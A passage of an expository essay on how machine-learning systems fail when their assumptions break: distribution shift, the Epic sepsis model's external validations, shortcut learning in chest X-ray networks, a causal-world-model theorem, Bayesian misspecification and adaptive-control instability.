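Their central example uses points on a line, which we can think of as patients' record numbers. All the training patients have odd numbers and are healthy. The new patients have even numbers, and their diagnoses are not given. The program receives only the numbers, and each rule it can choose classifies everyone below some cut-off as ill. Such rules can barely distinguish the two groups, since any stretch of the line contains about as many odd numbers as even ones. Covariate shift also holds trivially, because no number occurs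 in both groups and so none can have a different diagnosis in each.

Suppose the even-numbered patients are either all healthy or all ill, and the program receives exactly the same data in both cases. If it calls 30% of these new patients ill, it misdiagnoses 30% of them if all are healthy and 70% if all are ill. The two error rates add up to 100% whatever the program predicts, so in at least one case it does no better than a coin toss, however much data it has.

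A small distance between the domains is therefore not enough, even with covariate shift. A similar construction shows that a small λ is not enough either. Earlier work had shown that a small distance and a small λ are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. This matters because covariate shift is the assumption researchers most often invoke.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is reweighting, which weights each training example by p_T(x) / p_S(x), the frequency of its input in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled new data. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and raises it from almost nothing to 100% in the other, so a developer could not tell from the data whether reweighting would help or hurt.

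The paper acknowledges that adaptation clearly works in practice, and an unrealistic worst case, such as diagnosing patients by whether their record numbers are odd, may prove little about ordinary problems. But the same ambiguity arises in ordinary problems. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same unlabelled data but imply different error rates.

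In a simplified version of their example, half of the old mail is spam. The word "offer" appears in 90% of the spam and 30% of the wanted mail, and therefore in 60% of all messages. A crude filter that marks every message containing the word as spam is wrong 20% of the time. In the new mailbox, "offer" appears in 78% of messages. If this is label shift, the share of spam must have risen to 80%, and the filter's error rate falls to 14%. If it is covariate shift, a message with the word is still wanted a quarter of the time and one without it is still spam an eighth of the time, so the error rate rises to about 22%. Whether we conclude that the filter has improved or got worse depends on which shift we assume, and we can't confirm that assumption from the new mailbox.

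Garg and colleagues built a method that works fairly well anyway. If a classifier gets 80% of its held-out cases right, they find the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is their estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new data. Across various image and language datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also state that it, like every other method, must fail for some kinds of shift.

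More sophisticated methods also have limits. One popular approach trains a network to represent old and new inputs in the same terms, in the hope that a rule that works on the old inputs will also work on the new ones. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a simple example in which this fails because the appearance of each class has changed. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which unlabelled data provably helps.

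Labelled cases from the new setting remove most of the difficulty, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies to that setting's population. But they are expensive to obtain, especially when the condition is rare. At the sepsis rate in the Boston hospitals, 1,000 carefully reviewed hospitalisations would include only about 33 with sepsis. A sensitivity of 62% measured on 33 patients has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

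### How accuracy carries over

Theory does not settle how much accuracy models lose in practice, so researchers have built benchmarks to measure it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that arise in real use, whereas some other tests use artificial blurring and noise. The datasets include satellite images, photographs of wildlife and images of tissue.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, using several of these datasets and others. The two accuracies were strongly and positively correlated, regardless of model architecture, training set size or training duration. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including the tissue images and some artificially corrupted pictures.

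This was good news for developers, since it suggested that improving accuracy on familiar data usually improves it on shifted data too. But a correlation shows how models rank and gives little indication of how accurate each one will be. Three models that score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data could score 60%, 67% and 74% on shifted data, and the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated. A hospital choosing among them by their familiar-data scores would pick the right one but badly underestimate how often it errs. The models in the study are also old now. Among systems in current use, those that predict sepsis have the fullest record of what happens when a system moves between institutions.

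### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, so that staff can treat sepsis early. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, using about 38,500 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan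 team found 0.63.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the alert threshold the hospital used, Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

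Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before real use, and pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom others might have missed.

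The complaint about the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than 67% of the septic patients. The complaint about tuning is also an admission that the model's published accuracy does not automatically carry over to a new hospital.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the model's failure at Michigan to a difference in definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores produced after a clinician had already acted. He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what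 counts as sepsis and when it starts. Much of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore came from a change in y, the thing being predicted, which is closer to concept shift than to a change in the patients. A later Michigan study, which belongs with the problem of accidental cues, found the model no better than chance on data from before any tests or treatment.

The definition of sepsis matters for other models too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition applied, even though the model was tested at the health system where it was trained. Training locally doesn't help if the people who use the alerts define sepsis differently from how it was defined in training.

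But differences between patients did play a part. The Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. For *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed its use in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites fairly, they found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

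| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But the scores were not comparable across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown this.

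The table also shows the effect of prevalence. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis present on arrival more easily than sepsis that develops in hospital, which would explain the weaker results at the two large referral centres. They also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, but a hospital must still treat those patients. The system's own alerts may also have changed how doctors ordered tests and treatment, although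 sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels.

Because every site had tuned the model, this study doesn't measure how it performs without tuning. In their Boston study, Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned version, again silently, and got an AUC of 0.86. Because of how that figure was produced, it is weaker evidence than it seems that the new version works well at new sites.

The usual method gives each patient a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Ward staff can't choose scores this way because they don't know in advance who will develop sepsis or when, so the researchers also scored the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from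 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The two analyses used the same patients, hospitals and model but differed in what counted as a case. A test built from whole hospital stays does not sample the moments when a nurse has to decide whether to respond. The identical-distribution assumption can fail within a single hospital even when the patients are the same.

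The assumption can also fail over time. The editorial that accompanied the 2021 Michigan study warned that a model that succeeds in one period may not suit another. Much of the evidence on the revised model can't show how quickly it becomes outdated, because Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each site installed it. Their longest study period, in Oregon, lasted about 17 months. A hospital that tuned the model on past patients and has not checked it since is relying on an old measurement, much as the operators at Moerdijk relied on tests of an old catalyst.

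### Whether more data removes the problem

Many developers think that the answer is larger and more varied training data. A spam filter trained on the mail of a hundred million people may encounter few mailboxes unlike those in its training data. *Accuracy on the Line* supports this view, since it found that the gains from larger training sets mostly carried over to shifted data. The robotics results described earlier also support it, since a model with extra pretraining handled unseen objects far better. In the bound, variety shrinks the middle term by bringing the training data closer to the deployment data.

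Adding more data from the same sources helps much less than adding data from varied ones. Another million patients from the same hospitals would give a better estimate of the error there, but would not reduce the difference between those hospitals and a new one. Epic's 405,000 encounters were already a large sample by medical standards.

More varied training data doesn't shrink λ either when the right answer depends on something missing from the model's input. Suppose that half of all users want the shop's newsletter and half call it spam. A filter that receives only the message is wrong for half of them, even if it is trained on every mailbox. It also needs the user's identity as an input. The sepsis scores have a similar difficulty. A model trained on all four health systems at once would learn an average relation between patients' records and sepsis, which would not account for Michigan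 needing a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37.

Developers can give the model that information by adding the user, the hospital or the date to its inputs. This works for users and hospitals in the training data. For a new user or hospital, someone still has to collect labelled cases for tuning or local validation, and even a very large training set cannot include future patients.

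## Assuming that a good test score means the right rule was learned

A held-out test measures how often a model's answers are right, but not how the model arrives at them. Suppose that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass will agree on every photograph in the collection, including those held out for testing. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes this problem in detectors of fake news and sarcasm that relied on the length of the text. Setting aside a fifth of the data for testing could not expose the length rule, because the rule worked equally well on the training and test data.

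### Many rules with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The process returns only one of them, and which one often depends on something arbitrary, such as the random starting values. The right rule may well be among the candidates, which is not the case when the model cannot express that rule.

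"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives the example of an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow in proportion to exp((β − 1/D)t), so early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak under the first pair and about 5% under the second. More early case counts would hardly help to choose between them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

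Shortcut learning, described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), occurs when the chosen rule relies on a cue that merely accompanies the target, as grass accompanies cows. Underspecification can cause this, but so can a cue that really does improve the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the best-scoring rule has to use the ink. Every model trained on those photographs would tend to have this defect, whereas an underspecified process might have produced a sound model.

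A network that recognises cows by looking for grass is defective before anyone deploys it. A shift in the data, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, reveals the defect but does not cause it. A network that had learned the cow's shape would have no trouble with the same photograph.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times on the same data to find out how much the learned rule depended on chance. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one property. If the training data alone determined the rule, all the copies should perform about the same on these tests.

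| Models | Held-out score | Stress test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 copies of a standard image classifier | 75.9% (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Coarsely pixelated images | 19.7% (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| 30 copies of a larger image classifier | 86.2% (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Low-contrast images | 46.2% (standard deviation 1.9 points) |
| 100 copies of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs | Correlation with employment statistics of 0.3 to 0.7 |
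| 100 copies of a language model that works out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% | The same | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The corrupted images lowered the image classifiers' average accuracy, and underspecification widened the spread in accuracy among copies. A copy's held-out score gave little indication of its accuracy on the corrupted images. The spread was narrower on some other tests, including photographs of ordinary objects in unusual settings.

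The stereotype test for sentence similarity checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The ratings followed the actual share of women in each occupation closely in some copies and only weakly in others. How closely they did so had almost no relation to accuracy, so a model can evidently do the task well without strong stereotypes.

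Medical models showed the same instability. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the cameras in the training data but diverged on a new type of camera. The researchers also tested a model that predicts kidney injury from health records by shifting the recorded times of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant. Two copies that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions in response, mostly for different patients or at different times.

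These models are old, and their error rates can't be applied to current ones. But the experiments probably underestimate the problem for the models they tested, because developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as how fast to adjust the parameters.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Shortcuts are easiest to demonstrate when the cue is visible. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others.

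A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861.

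Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Maps of the regions that influenced its predictions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

A network may be able to identify the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia. To test whether the hospital affected predictions, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

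| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from the two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on its internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. The internal results are strong evidence of a shortcut. The Indiana results are less certain because images from only 39 patients there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, though they did worse at each other's hospitals.

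During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then coincided perfectly with the diagnosis, which made such shortcuts almost inevitable. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built one dataset this way and a second with both kinds of image from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other.

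DeGrave and colleagues used several methods to find the cues. Maps of influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image, which reflect how the patient was positioned. They then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positives and vice versa. It altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added and removed markers.

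In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. This reduced the positive image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The predicted probability was still about 99%, because it had been extremely close to 100% before the swap. The marker therefore strongly influenced the prediction but was not its only basis.

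The researchers also considered other explanations for the difference between internal and external scores. The difference remained when they used simpler networks, and also when they counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The second check matters because a person can test positive for COVID-19 and have normal-looking lungs. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, but quotes DeGrave's view that clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

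Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect whether the diagnosis can be predicted from image sharpness or contrast alone. The networks detected both shortcuts in a dataset assembled by computer scientists and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But a detector for sharpness and contrast would not detect a marker.

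### Shortcuts in newer models

Vision-language models train on far more varied material than a few hospital archives, but they also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in questions about real images and tested 15 large models on them. Even the best models often relied on the misleading cue, and improving their answers on such questions somewhat reduced their overall performance. *MVI-Bench* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the usual tests, which score the answer without checking whether it is based on what the image shows.

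AI agents can also learn a shortcut for deciding what to do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Some of the factual questions, for which a web search is useful, contained a meaningless tag. When the same tag appeared in mathematics problems at test time, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another.

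The reverse experiment mostly failed to produce a shortcut. After researchers attached a cue to mathematics problems, where running code is useful, the cue increased how often the agents ran code on factual questions by only about zero to 3.8 points. The two training sets were equally unbalanced, so a cue that reliably accompanies a task does not always become a shortcut. A developer who knows only that the training data contain such a cue can't yet tell whether the agent will use it.

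### Rules that follow causes

What separates a shortcut from a sound rule is often the kind of relation behind it. A causal model represents such relations as arrows from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. In a simplified model of the X-rays, the hospital affects both the pneumonia rate and the style of marker, and pneumonia produces cloudy areas in the lungs:

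P(hospital, pneumonia, marker, clouding) = P(hospital) P(pneumonia | hospital) P(marker | hospital) P(clouding | pneumonia)

Each factor describes one mechanism. An intervention, meaning an outside change to a variable, replaces that variable's factor and leaves the rest unchanged. If Mount Sinai buys new markers, P(marker | hospital) changes and a rule based on the markers stops working, but a rule based on clouding still works because pneumonia looks the same as before. In a hospital with a different pneumonia rate, the clouding rule would need only the correction for how common the disease is. However, any of these mechanisms could also change. A new scanner, for example, could change how pneumonia looks in an image.

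If rules that follow causes carry over, we may ask whether a system that adapts well must have learned the causes. Two researchers at Google DeepMind answer yes, under certain conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make the following assumptions:

1. A causal model describes the environment and includes every common cause of its variables. The agent need not observe all of these variables.
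2. The agent makes a decision and receives a score, or utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the score. Diagnosis can meet this condition, but treatment cannot.
3. The best decision rule depends on the environment, so at least one change in the probabilities makes a different rule best.
4. The agent is told what has changed and does well without retraining. Its average score is within a small amount δ, the regret, of the best possible.
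5. It does this for every mixture of local interventions, which are changes that set a variable's new value without reference to the other variables. Fixing a variable at one value is an example.

Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. The theorem excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments in which a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

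The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether unseen patients are ill and scores a point for each correct guess. We don't know the share of ill patients, p, but we can tell the agent that somebody has made a random fraction q of them ill. The best guess changes from "healthy" to "ill" when

q + (1 − q)p = ½

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. If we tell it that everyone has been exposed to a virus, it switches at about 0.17, so p is now 0.4. If we tell it instead that everyone has been made to cough, it still switches at 0.375. We can infer from its guesses that exposure causes the illness and coughing doesn't, even if the agent never states this.

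Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment. To assess risk there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms, and so must any AI system that does the job equally well.

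### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is conditional, so it does not show that any existing system has learned a causal model. The pneumonia network trained on two hospitals does not meet the fourth condition even for a move to Indiana, let alone for every possible intervention. A high held-out score is not enough to meet it either, because the score covers only one distribution. Real systems may adapt well to some changes and badly to others. Richens and Everitt expect such systems to contain partial causal knowledge, but their theorem does not specify how much.

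The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a causal model. The data may not contain the necessary information, because records of symptoms and diagnoses can fit several causal graphs equally well. Richens and Everitt point out that in this case the agent can't learn to adapt, however strongly its training rewards adaptation. Developers then need experiments or further assumptions.

The proof also assumes a fixed set of variables, so it doesn't cover a change that introduces a new one, such as a disease nobody had considered. The second condition excludes agents whose actions alter the world they are judged on, and so excludes most robots. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title describes such an extension.

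### When the cue is still there

A developer might reply that a shortcut is harmless wherever the cue persists. If a hospital always uses its portable scanner for its sickest patients, a rule that takes the scanner into account will keep improving predictions there. D'Amour and colleagues accept this in principle, writing that the kidney model's reliance on the pattern of blood tests may or may not cause trouble, depending on how stable the pattern is where people use the model.

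But a cue can persist across hospitals and still be useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tubes could score well on X-ray archives from hospitals everywhere but miss emergency patients who haven't been treated and don't have a tube yet. The Epic sepsis model's failure on data from before any tests or treatment suggests a similar weakness.

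Testing a model at other hospitals does not reveal that it relies on a cue present at all of them. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 were more common in one sex, a network could infer sex from the X-ray and appear to detect the disease in every hospital. Sex might be a legitimate clue to a patient's risk, but it is not the radiographic evidence of disease that the doctor ordered the X-ray to find.

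The reply also holds only if somebody knows what the cue is and notices when it changes. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. They realised only after looking through the images by hand that the department used another manufacturer's scanners and stored its images with the colours inverted. A hospital that didn't know its model relied on this difference would have no reason to retest the model when it replaced the scanners.

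Removing a shortcut can also leave the test score almost unchanged. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, its held-out score stayed the same. Removing the ink from the skin photographs would probably lower the test score, but some of that score is credit for judgements that doctors had already made.

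## Assuming that the model leaves out nothing that matters

A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them could have learned to use their shape instead, because it could express that rule too. In other cases, every rule that a system can express is wrong. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y; θ), one for each value of its parameters θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some value θ* gives the distribution that the data came from, and misspecified if no value does. Learning theorists call correct specification realizability, which means that the truth is one of the hypotheses.

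A model can leave things out without being misspecified. "Heads with probability one half" leaves out the thumb, the air and the table, but it is still correct for a fair coin. An omission does harm when it makes every available hypothesis wrong, and the data may not show this clearly. Jewson points out, for example, that an outlier, a data point far from the rest, can come from a faulty measurement or from something real that the model leaves out.

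### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to shift probability among hypotheses as data arrive. Suppose a program considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.8, and starts by giving them equal probability. The coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. After 100 typical tosses, with 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are

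(0.375 × 3.5)⁵⁰ = 1.3125⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

in favour of 0.3, which is false.

If someone offers the program a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, it will value the ticket at 70 cents. At a price of 65 cents, it calculates an expected gain of five cents per toss, but it loses 15 cents on average. The tosses could reveal the error, since a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads would extremely rarely give 50 or more heads in 100 tosses. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and 50 heads would be even less likely if the chance of heads were 0.8.

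The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis p fits a true distribution g is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(g, p) = Σ g(y) log(g(y) / p(y))

which for the fair coin is 0.087 for the first hypothesis and 0.223 for the second. The difference, 0.136, is the average amount by which each toss raises the logarithm of the odds. Over 100 tosses that comes to 13.6, and e¹³·⁶ is about 800,000. The program's confidence therefore grows exponentially with the number of tosses, although the hypothesis it favours never gets any closer to the truth.

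The posterior is the probability distribution over hypotheses after the data have come in. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, for a much wider class of models and again under certain conditions, the posterior gathers near the values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

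Berk's set can contain several values, and the posterior need not settle on one of them. If the program's hypotheses for the probability of heads are 0.3 and 0.7, a fair coin is equally far from both, and the odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3) raised to the power of heads minus tails. A surplus of ten heads in 100 tosses is ordinary, yet it puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7. Tails may later get ten ahead, and the odds will then be about 4,800 to 1 for 0.3.

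A bad prior is much easier to recover from than a missing hypothesis. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, and give it a prior probability of only one in a million. It becomes the leading hypothesis after about 150 typical tosses. Jewson similarly writes that, for models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot cure misspecification.

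Misspecification can also make the program's estimate of its uncertainty wrong. Suppose the program now considers every possible rate of heads, but a faulty logger records each toss twice, and the program treats the records as independent. After 100 tosses, it calculates as if there had been 200. Its estimate is still right on average, but its 95% interval extends about seven percentage points either side of the estimate instead of ten. Over many repetitions, such intervals would contain the true rate only about 83% of the time.

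### More data and poor predictions

The coin program with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.8 quickly settles on the better one, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a Bayesian program can fail to settle on the best of its hypotheses for a very long time. Their program predicts a number y from a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. It can use up to 50 inputs, of which only four matter, and it assumes the noise is equally large everywhere.

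The researchers made that assumption false in an apparently harmless way. For each data point, they simulated a fair coin toss to decide whether to generate an ordinary noisy point or an "easy" point, at which all the inputs and y were exactly zero. The easy points lie on the line that the program ought to find, which it could represent correctly.

Instead, the posterior put most of its weight on models with many irrelevant inputs. Its predictions were poor, and worse than the posterior implied they would be. The same method performed excellently when the data contained only ordinary points. When the data included easy points, it recovered only with very large samples, and it needed even more data when the researchers raised the number of inputs to 100. They concluded that it would probably never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, which their experiments suggest but do not prove.

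The complicated models win because their average can imitate the real noise, which no single model that assumes equal noise everywhere can do. Their many elaborate curves agree at the easy points and disagree elsewhere, so averaging them gives a forecast that is narrow at the easy points and wide where the curves disagree. The average therefore scores well on the probabilities it assigns, even though its central predictions are bad.

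Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the program ignores the data. The right value for the faulty logger is one half, but in general nobody knows the right value, so SafeBayes tries a range of values and keeps the one that would have best predicted each data point from the earlier ones. It chose about 0.4 in one experiment with easy points. It did far better than the ordinary rule when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse when the model was right.

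The paper describes its data as "evilly chosen" and says that further study is needed to learn whether real data behave this way. The repair is also limited because, as Jewson notes, a single learning rate cannot in general correct the stated uncertainty of every parameter at once.

### An adaptive controller on the wrong plant

A system that acts faces an additional danger, because its mistaken conclusions affect the data it gets next. Engineers found a clear case of this in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers would remain stable. The proofs assumed that the engineers knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of separate lags between its input and its output. (The plant is the machine or process under control.)

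Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when this assumption is false. They took a controller designed for a plant with a single lag, such as dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the input and y the output. The controller has two settings and computes

u = k_r r + k_y y

from the command r and the measured output y. It also compares y with the output of a reference model, which represents how the plant ought to respond. Calling the difference e, the controller adjusts its settings at the rates

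dk_r/dt = −e r and dk_y/dt = −e y

If the output is too high and the command is positive, for example, k_r falls, and so does the input.

The simulated plant had the expected lag of about one second, plus two extra lags, roughly fifteen times as fast, that the model left out. Control engineers call such behaviour unmodelled dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues argue that every physical system has them, and that trying to model them all is futile.

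| Command | Disturbance in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

The system can become unstable in two ways, the first of which depends on frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, the three lags together delay the plant's response by half a cycle, so a correction meant to lower the output raises it instead. The error then grows, and the controller responds with larger corrections. A plant with one lag cannot delay the response by more than a quarter of a cycle, which is why the proofs worked for it.

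The second route works at any frequency. When the command is constant at 2 and the reference output has settled there too, the measured output is 2 + e. Then k_r changes at the rate −2e and k_y at the rate −2e − e², so the gap between the two settings changes at the rate

d(k_r − k_y)/dt = e²

A square is never negative, so the gap can only widen. No choice of settings removes the disturbance completely, but the update rule responds to every remaining error as if the settings were wrong.

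This drift does no visible harm for a long time, because any pair of settings that adds up to 0.5 holds this plant's output at the commanded level on average. The controller could therefore drift from settings of about 1.1 and −0.6 to 17.5 and −17 while the output looked much the same. The single-lag plant would be stable at those final values, but the real plant becomes unstable when k_y falls to about −17.

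Testing might well miss this instability. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as long to cause instability, so a controller could pass a trial of many hours and still fail later.

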